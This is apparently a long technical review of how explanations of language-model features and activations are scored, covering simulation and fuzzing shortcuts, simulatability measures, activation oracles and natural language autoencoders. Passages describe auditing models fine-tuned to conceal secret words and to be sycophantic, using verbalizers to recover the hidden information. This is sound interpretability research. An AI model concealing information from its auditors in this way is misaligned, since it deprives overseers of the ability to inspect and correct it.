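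Changing the scorer changes the score even when the explanation stays the same. EleutherAI found this for detection and fuzzing with scorers of different sizes, although the scores correlated across sizes, so using a smaller scorer mostly shifts scores up or down together. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores. In simulation, the scorer has to give a number for every token instead of a yes or no, which leaves more room for a strong model to do better.

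Chen provides the clearest figures. One scorer, Jev, is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The table gives average simulation scores. In the shuffled control, the scorer receives another feature's explanation.

| Features | Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 autoencoder features, GPT-2 small | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
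| 49 autoencoder features, GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| 400 neurons, GPT-2 XL | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| 400 neurons, GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | 0.160 | – |

For the 49 features, Jev and Llama were given the same explanations and the same text, so the difference between 0.331 and 0.194 comes entirely from the scorer. On the 400 neurons, Chen also tried two small open models of the same type as Jev, with 322 and 421 million parameters. They scored 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled explanations. A researcher with only those two scorers would have concluded that GPT-4's explanations of the neurons were worthless, and would have missed structure because the graders were weak.

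The controls in the table show that Jev and Llama need the right explanation to score well, but not that either makes full use of it. The score of 0.331 is therefore a lower limit on how well the explanations can predict these features.

Researchers have also trained simulators specially for the job, which can raise scores for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Chen's small scorer, with 22.7 million parameters, was trained on the stored snippets of 360 features to predict which tokens a feature fires on. On 100 other features, it scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438, or 83% as much, when trained without them. The version with explanations fell to 0.193 on passages cut at random positions, so much of what it had learned was evidently specific to how the website prepares its snippets.

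When Chen instead trained the scorer with explanations and left the explanation blank only in the test, the scorer kept just 12% of its score. The scorer may have relied on the explanations, or it may have failed because it had never seen a blank one in training. Training a second scorer without explanations is the better control, because it measures how well a scorer can learn to perform without them.

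### Pipeline settings and autoencoder design

Researchers often use these scores to compare autoencoders. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores are stable enough for such comparisons. The study varied four settings that should matter little: the body of text, the random draw of active examples, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. It also compared three autoencoder designs. The experiments used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 active features in each experiment.

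Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when a setting changes, and about 0 if a feature's score under one setting does not help predict its score under another. The table lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Setting that changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
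|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely change with a paraphrase but change almost completely with a new draw of examples. For both, the ten best-explained features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, which is less than one feature when there are 250.

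In every test on both models, the four settings together caused more variation than the choice of autoencoder design. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the body of text accounted for 50%. Some of the text's effect may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code would rarely activate on Wikipedia. But simulation rankings also did not agree between two general collections of web text.

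This is a stronger argument against choosing individual features by their scores than against comparing autoencoders, because comparisons of autoencoders normally average over hundreds of features, which largely cancels out the noise from a random draw. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the text, however. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four bodies of text, so two papers could report quite different averages for the same autoencoder.

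van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every condition, while Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed best with people. Both can't hold for the same scores. The highest correlation that a noisy score can have with anything is roughly the square root of its reliability. If fuzzing had a reliability of 0.25, as it does here when only the wording changes, it could correlate with human ratings at no more than about 0.5, and Paulo and colleagues found 0.69. Their fuzzing scores must have been more reliable, so the reliability of fuzzing probably also depends on the pipeline.

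All this variation arose with a single scorer, Gemini Flash. Changing the scorer as well would add to it.

### Scoring well without reading the explanation

Chen also used fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia to examine how much of the answer a scorer's other inputs reveal. A typical run has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones, which the software marks as follows.

1. In an active passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage.
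2. It counts all active tokens in the active passages, including weak ones, takes the average per passage and rounds up. Call the result *n*.
3. In every inactive passage, it marks *n* tokens picked by a random number generator.

Suppose the activations in an active passage are 10, 4, 2 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. The software marks two tokens, because only 10 and 4 reach the threshold of 3. But the passage has four active tokens, and if the other active passages are similar, the software marks four tokens in every inactive passage. On GPT-2 small, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active passages had 1.9.

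A rule can therefore answer "active" unless a passage has exactly *n* marks, without reading the text or the explanation. This count rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 1,001 stored runs for 500 features, while the language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838. The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen has to supply *n*, which the software computes from the activations. Chen later found a rule that needs only the marks in the run and answers "active" if a passage has fewer marks than the run's maximum.

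| Fuzzing items | Explanation-free rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1,001 runs | Count, given *n* | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 1,001 runs | Fewer marks than the maximum | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 new features | Fewer marks than the maximum | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Gemma, 27 runs | Count, given *n* | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Gemma, 27 runs | Fewer marks than the maximum | 0.837 | 0.794 |

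Chen fixed the second rule before testing it on the 500 new features, so its success on them doesn't come from choosing a rule to fit them. The 27 Gemma runs are too few to tell whether the rule really beats the scorers on that model.

Simulation data have similar weaknesses. In 91% of the active snippets stored for GPT-2, the feature peaks on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 without using the explanation or the text. Jev and Llama-3.1-8B, which could read both, scored 0.478 and 0.386 on a smaller set of these snippets.

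OpenAI's original test sets have a different problem, because correlation over all tokens mixes two abilities. A simulator may know which passages excite a neuron, or which tokens within a passage do. Chen separates the two with the identity

*r* = *r_w* √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r_b* *η* *η̂*

Here *r_w* is the correlation between predicted and real activations within passages, *r_b* is the correlation between their passage averages, and *η*² and *η̂*² are the shares of variation in the real and predicted activations that lie between passages. A predictor that gives every token in a passage the same value has *η̂* = 1, which removes the first term, so its score can't exceed *η*. On the 400 neurons, *η* averaged 0.288. Someone who knew only each passage's average activation could therefore score 0.288 on average, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Knowing those averages requires measuring the neuron,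 but a score of 0.160 still needn't reflect any skill at picking out tokens.

### Do the scorers take the shortcut?

A shortcut can exist in the data without language models using it. Chen checked the two main scorers on active passages with *n* marks, which the count rule gets wrong. Neither scorer accepted these less often than other active passages, so there is no sign that either counts marks. There is some evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash uses a different shortcut, because it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Such passages may also be harder to judge, but Llama 3.1 70B accepted them only about 4 points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant.

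Chen then rebuilt the items so that inactive passages had the same patterns of marks as active ones. The count rule fell to chance, at 0.499. Llama 70B's score, which had been 0.861 on the original items in this experiment, changed by only 0.001. Paulo and colleagues' control with random explanations also suggests that the scorer wasn't relying on the marks. Their fuzzing scores had a median of 0.51 with random explanations and about 0.76 with real ones. A scorer that relied on the marks would have done well with both, though their items may not have had the same flaw.

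So Llama's fuzzing score probably depends on the explanation, but the original items couldn't have shown this. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule on a list, chosen beforehand, of rules that don't use the explanation, and the same scorer fails to beat them with a shuffled explanation. The 49-feature experiment with Jev was designed to allow this test. Chen cut 64-token windows at random positions so that the middle position gave no clue to the answer, and always predicting the middle token scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. Passing this test still doesn't show that the network learned the feature, since Heap and colleagues obtained good explanation scores from random networks.

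Chen's results cast more doubt on the size of published scores than on how they rank features. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the stored snippets to 0.331 on the new windows, but a follow-up experiment showed that the difference was mainly due to the length of the windows, not the position of the peak. The two sets of scores ranked the features fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

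Chen also re-examined a published comparison in which a dictionary of 131,000 entries beat one of 16,000 on fuzzing, by 0.76 to 0.73. The count rule does slightly worse on the larger dictionary, so a scorer that used it would have made the gap smaller. Equalising the marks hardly changed the gap. However, Chen's own scorer put the smaller dictionary slightly ahead whether or not the marks were equalised, by less than the margin of error, so this experiment didn't reproduce the published order. It is also unclear whether Chen's test for changed rankings could detect a real change, because the position cue Chen planted raised the scores but hardly altered their order, leaving no change for the test to detect.

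### Explanations of what a feature does

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether an explanation predicts when a feature fires, but some features are easier to describe by their effects. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature in Pythia that fires on unrelated function words and punctuation but makes the model more likely to produce "her" and "she". The correct explanation is that the feature promotes gendered pronouns. To predict when the feature fires, the scorer would have to infer from each passage whether Pythia was about to produce such a pronoun, mostly without help from the explanation. A correct explanation of this kind can therefore easily get a low score.

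Paulo and colleagues therefore add a test of the feature's effects. They let the model write text normally and with the feature artificially strengthened, then measure how much more probable a scorer finds the explanation after reading the altered text:

*S* = E[log *p*(explanation | altered text)] − E[log *p*(explanation | normal text)]

This score was slightly higher on average for features with low fuzzing scores, so some features that seem uninterpretable from their inputs do have describable effects. A strong enough intervention makes almost any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe, so comparisons are fair only between interventions of equal strength.

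Conversely, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even GPT-4's highest-confidence explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named in the explanations.

### Predicting a model's behaviour

Language models also grade explanations of a whole model's behaviour, such as a list of words that influenced a classifier or a chatbot's account of its own reasoning. The usual criterion is simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measure it as

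Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction removes whatever the simulator can predict without the explanation, but it doesn't correct for an explanation that gives away the answer. For example, "The answer is surgeon, because the text describes a surgeon" makes the output perfectly predictable without explaining it.

Peter Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability in 2020 to deal with this. They give the simulator only the explanation and count the explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the model's output from it. They compute Δ separately for items with leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two results with equal weight.

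Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. These raise the simulator's accuracy on their items from 50% to 100%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 50%. The plain Δ is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 38 points, but the adjusted score, which averages the two groups equally, is (50 − 10) / 2 = 20 points. The adjusted score still depends on the simulator, because a more capable one can infer the output from subtler hints and will classify more explanations as leaking.

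### Simulators that already know the task

ConSim, a 2025 method, automates simulatability tests for concept-based explanations. The simulator first gets a description of a classification task, sometimes with examples of the classifier's predictions and a list of concepts associated with each class. It then predicts the classifier's output on new texts, for which it gets no explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues replicated ConSim's broad ranking of methods for finding concepts and extended the experiments to lists of important words and written justifications.

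With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, explanations based on concepts and important words produced statistically significant gains, but the gains were small compared with the variation between experiments. This is partly because simulators often scored above 0.7 with no information about the classifier, when given only the task description and class names.

That is more impressive than it sounds, because half the test texts are ones that the classifier got wrong. Let *a* be the simulator's agreement with the classifier on texts that the classifier got right, and *b* its agreement on the others. The score is

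(*a* + *b*) / 2

A simulator that always gives the correct class has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and scores 0.5. Since *a* can't exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires *b* to be at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. A simulator with that score must therefore predict at least 40% of the classifier's errors without having seen any of its predictions.

Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mostly solve the classification task directly and pay little attention to the explanation. The simulators' answers on IMDB film reviews fit this well, as they were correct almost 100% of the time. But the formula gives a score of only about 0.5 for solving the task correctly, so scores above 0.7 require the simulator and classifier to make the same mistakes. Both may find the same texts misleading, or some of the classifier's "errors" may be correct answers to texts that are mislabeled in the dataset.

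Changing the explanations often made no difference to the score. In one experiment, the classifier used biographies to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons. One method associated "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

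Explanations helped most clearly on GoEmotions, where the classes include near-synonyms such as anger and annoyance. Simulators did worse there without explanations, so they had more room to improve. This is a reason to test explanations on tasks the simulator can't already do. Poché and colleagues recommend new or semantically difficult tasks.

The results also depend on the simulator. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 showed small gains like Qwen's, and the three models agreed on about 85% of their predictions. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern. It also agreed less with the classifier, and Poché and colleagues suspect that it was less capable of the task. Researchers who tested only Llama could have concluded that the explanations were at fault. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations, or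 might need them even less.

### Hiding the names of the classes

To keep simulators from relying on prior knowledge of the task, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator then has to infer what each label means from the examples and explanations, and can only guess if it has neither.

Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation, in which the only concept associated with each class is the class's own name. When class names are visible, it explains "surgeon" by "surgeon". When they are hidden, it reveals that Class_0 means surgeon, so the simulator can classify texts as it would with visible names. This baseline scored higher than every real method in the tests with hidden names, although it contains no information about how the classifier works.

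Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "scalpel" and "operating theatre" identify the surgeon almost as well. A good explanation of a surgeon classifier would probably mention scalpels too, so even with the names removed, it would be hard to tell useful content from a disguised label. Leakage adjustment doesn't apply directly, because the simulator never receives an explanation of the texts it is tested on.

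### Whose behaviour does the explanation predict?

In Hong and Roth's test, a model answers a question about a passage and explains its answer. GPT-5-mini then predicts how the model will answer another question about the same passage, once with the explanation and once without it. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation adds to the share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

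| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning looks the most informative about the model. To check this, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning produced an average gain of 18.2 points in predicting Mistral and Qwen, compared with 24.0 points in predicting Llama itself. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task. The evidence for this is stronger than their comparison suggests, because Mistral and Qwen are harder to predict. Even the reasoning of Mistral and Qwen produced an average gain of only 20.3 points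 in predicting their own answers, so Llama's reasoning was about 90% as useful.

Most of the simulator's gain therefore came from help with reading the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Any careful reader's notes would have helped GPT-5-mini there. The gain also depended on the simulator, since Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points with GPT-5-mini but 17.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

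Swapping explanations between models serves as a control, as shuffling them between features does for Jev. GPT-5-mini kept most of its gain after swapping, whereas Jev had almost no gain after shuffling. Early simulatability studies used people as simulators, but such studies are expensive, so researchers turned to language models. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match a person's when both are given the same explanation.

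## When a language model puts an activation into words, whose knowledge is in the text?

Unlike an explainer that reads passages, a verbalizer works from the activation itself, so it can describe what a model represents at a single token. But a verbalizer is also a language model that has extensive knowledge of the world, and its description may come mostly from that knowledge rather than from the activation.

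### How an activation enters a prompt

A language model's layers process the vector at each position in the same way whether or not it came from a word. A researcher can therefore write a prompt with a placeholder token, such as a question mark, and insert an activation from another model, called the target, at that position. The model given the prompt, called the verbalizer, processes the activation along with the words around it.

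The main methods differ in how much training the verbalizer gets. Patchscopes, from 2024, needs none if the verbalizer and the target are the same model. It copies the activation of one token into a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the model continues the text. The continuation may be plausible without reflecting the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the activation.

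LatentQA, also from 2024, fine-tunes the verbalizer on questions and answers. The target holds a conversation under an instruction such as "Act like a pirate." The verbalizer receives activations from that conversation and learns to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?"

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two kinds of training data. One consists of yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In the other, the verbalizer predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The full training set has about a million examples. An activation oracle adds the activation to the placeholder's vector instead of replacing it:

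*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the placeholder's vector after the second layer and *v* is the activation. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 10), the result is (3, 9). An activation of (0, 20) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In the Taboo task, each of 20 models hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, prompting the model worked better than the oracle.

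### The same answers without an activation

Suppose the target reads a sentence about the United States and the verbalizer, asked for the country's currency, answers "dollar". The target may have already retrieved that word, in which case the verbalizer could find it in the activation. But the verbalizer could also recover only "United States" from the activation and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge.

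In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested verbalizers on questions like this, which earlier studies had used as evidence that verbalization works. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the target's internal states but not by prompting the target. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the question and the original text, without activations. The table shows average accuracy across six kinds of question.

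| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Even the low Patchscopes scores reflect lenient scoring, because the method got one attempt per layer of the verbalizer and passed if any attempt contained the answer.

Millicent Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from layer 15 activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. Llama averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the LatentQA verbalizer on the same layer. These questions therefore can't show that verbalizers do more than reconstruct the text, though the result doesn't prove that they work that way.

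In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people. The verbalizer had not seen these biographies. The LatentQA verbalizer got a person's country right 72% of the time when the biographies followed the stereotypes associated with each name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. Its answers about the shuffled target matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, so most of the 72% probably came from guessing based on names. When both the names and the attributes were made up, accuracy was 0% on all six attributes.

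In the reverse test, which is the most telling, the verbalizer had been trained on the made-up people and the target had not, so a faithful description would score zero. The LatentQA verbalizer averaged 27%, slightly more than the 24% it scored when both models had been trained on them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so many of the correct answers may be due to chance. But the values were invented and the target had never been trained on them, so the verbalizer must have supplied them itself.

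The 0% scores are weaker evidence. The target could recite the invented facts when asked, but they may not have been present in the first 15 layers, which were the ones the verbalizer read. With more varied training, Karvonen and colleagues did recover biographical facts that existed only in a fine-tuned target's weights.

### Text inversion

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) uses the term "text inversion" for cases where an oracle answers by recovering the words near an activation. If a model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered those two words. Activation oracles are especially prone to this because in about 600,000 of their million training examples, the task is to recover nearby words.

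In one experiment, the researchers varied the problem they gave the target but kept the target's words the same. The problem was either complete, such as one giving a pool's length and width, or incomplete, giving only the pool's area. At 54 points, they made the target write the same neutral words for the incomplete problem as for the complete one, for example "No, because it's a". They then asked the oracle whether the target was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it never identified the missing fact when there was one.

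This looks like text inversion, but the activations at those neutral words may not have encoded that anything was missing. Testing whether a probe could distinguish the two conditions from the same activations would have shown whether the oracle missed information they contained.

Other failures suggest that the oracle's answers reflect its own knowledge and tendencies. It kept answering 10 or 12 when asked which number the target was about to output, even when the right answer was −8,369. On topics censored in China, it answered at least as well without an activation as with one. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and Qwen already contains the censored facts.

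Some of the results were positive. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 points at which a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. In about 100 of them, the oracle gave a correct and specific reason that a language model could not work out from the preceding text. But when they edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases to change the reason, the oracle updated its answer correctly in only eight, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the activations it had been given.

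In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the poor results to measurement. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle scored 0.50 accuracy because it tended to answer "No" to everything. The probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. This is a good reason to avoid plain accuracy, but it may not explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROC, which was 0.60 at best. A bias towards "No" could have lowered that figure only if they computed it from the oracle's final answers instead of its probabilities.

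Bauer and colleagues also changed the training data to make text inversion less useful. A language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part whose answer shouldn't be clear from the text of the first. The oracle has to answer from the first part's activations. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance.

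### Same words, different models

The best reply to the text-inversion critique compares models that receive identical text but have different weights. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used four language models and three fine-tuned copies of each, which conceal the words "moon", "ship" and "snow" respectively. They gave the three copies the same prompts, none of which contained any of these words, and described the copies' activations with a verbalizer trained only on the original model. The descriptions included the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

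The information must have come from the activations, because only they differed. The text and the verbalizer were the same, so neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the result.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, went further by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's at the same token and putting the difference into words. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the text contributes to both activations. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the copies. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where a model's activations can't depend on what the user asks.

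However, a model trained to hint constantly at one word may carry an unusually strong trace of it. Jakkli and colleagues added a pirate concept to a model's activations, too weakly to show in its writing, and found that an oracle could still detect it. They suggest that fine-tuning may similarly shift all of a model's activations in one direction. In that case, success with secret words shows that verbalizers can read a persistent signal, but it is weaker evidence that they can identify what caused a particular answer.

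### Does a model explain itself best?

If shared knowledge helps a verbalizer, the target model should be its own best verbalizer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B. A judge compared the descriptions with reference labels. The researchers also tried the trained models on whole activations and scored the results by simulation. Both scores are out of 100.

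| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | Features, judge | Whole activations, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The 70-billion-parameter model's activations are longer than the target's, so it needs a projection to convert the target's vectors. The model did much better when the researchers first fitted this projection to match the two models' activations on the same text.

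Belinda Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with different weights, explained the target's activations as well as the target did. The advantage seems to come from having activations in similar coordinates. This fits the researchers' finding that the similarity of two models' activations predicts how well one explains the other. Qwen and the large Llama may therefore have scored poorly because they had trouble reading the format of the activations. On whole activations, both did worse than an untrained copy of the target.

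Coordinates can't explain another of their results, because the explainer in this task receives only text. Models learned to predict whether Qwen3-8B would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if someone removed a hint such as "Hint: B". Qwen3-8B got the prediction exactly right 83% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 58%. A copy of Qwen may predict Qwen's answers more easily because it has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes. Predicting this way doesn't require any ability to inspect internal states.

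The advantage disappeared in a more varied test with the same two models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen and Llama to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For each target, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples, and the target predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. The researchers suggest that the earlier effect may be fragile, or that a broad task needs more data for the advantage to appear.

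### Hidden from which reader?

A model may also recognise something in a text that it can't or won't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a verbalizer can bring out such latent knowledge. They used three properties that help a model predict the next word but that chatbots probably aren't trained to state:

- the age group of a blogger (three groups)
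- the period in which someone wrote a piece of prose (three periods between 1700 and 1920)
- the native language of someone writing an essay in English (nine languages)

They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B then had to name the property, once from the document and once from a verbalizer's descriptions of Qwen's own activations at four to eight random positions. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

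Given only the documents, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen. The documents therefore already contained the information, which the data-processing inequality also implies, since Qwen computes its activations from the text. The descriptions made that information usable by Qwen. Bazzani and Mossing therefore warn that the test doesn't transfer to models as capable as Opus, for which researchers would have to find harder properties.

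The descriptions may also contain knowledge that wasn't Qwen's. The verbalizer was first trained on texts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had read each passage and listed the features most useful for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer could have learned from Sonnet to comment on archaic prose or foreign phrasing. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores rose sharply during the first 100 steps of later training, which didn't use Sonnet. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen trained on Sonnet's texts but given documents instead of activations.

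### What a description adds to the transcript

An auditor normally has both the transcript and the descriptions, so the practical question is what the descriptions add to the transcript. Conditional probing uses the same idea. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues measured what the descriptions added, whereas Bazzani and Mossing compared documents and descriptions separately.

The researchers collected surprising behaviours from real conversations and looked for prompt edits that changed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A predictor model then read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's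 frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the frequency by at most 15.

Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 edits.

| Predictor sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
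| Also a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools did influence the predictors' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

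The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 effective edits. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001.

A plausible description can also point to the wrong cause. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The transcript-only predictor gave the right answer a probability of 0.56. The predictor with access to the descriptions gave it only 0.32, because the descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Gemma may well associate the name with famous streamers, but that association wasn't why it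 looked up the channel.

Verbalizers might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody has thought of. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues checked this for four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain odd behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. For every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

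These results cover behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt, but auditors most need other tools for behaviours where no such edit exists. The predictors also couldn't change the prompt or the activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so it is unknown how far above 0.82 even a perfect reader of activations could score.

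## If an activation can be rebuilt from a text, is the text true?

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no known answers, because its reconstructor grades each text by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic considers an explanation good if it "leads to an accurate reconstruction". The reconstructor is a powerful grader because it consists of most of a large language model, learns from a huge number of activations, and trains together with the verbalizer it grades.

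### How the training works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a complete copy. It receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It processes the text, and a learned linear map with a constant added turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

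1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the list.
2. The verbalizer then writes its own texts for a batch of new activations.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each text. The smaller the squared distance to the original, the higher the text's reward.
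4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that earn high rewards. A penalty grows as its word choices drift from those it would have made after the warm start.
5. In the same step, the reconstructor adjusts its weights to bring its guesses closer to the originals.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until training ends. Both vectors have length 1 when the system compares them, so the squared distance between them depends only on their directions. It equals 2 − 2 cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the vectors.

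The warm start typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

In early experiments without a warm start, the text became garbled in some runs while FVE went up. The warm start and the penalty guard against this, but they also tie the text to Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this introduces "unknown biases".

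### The developers' own checks

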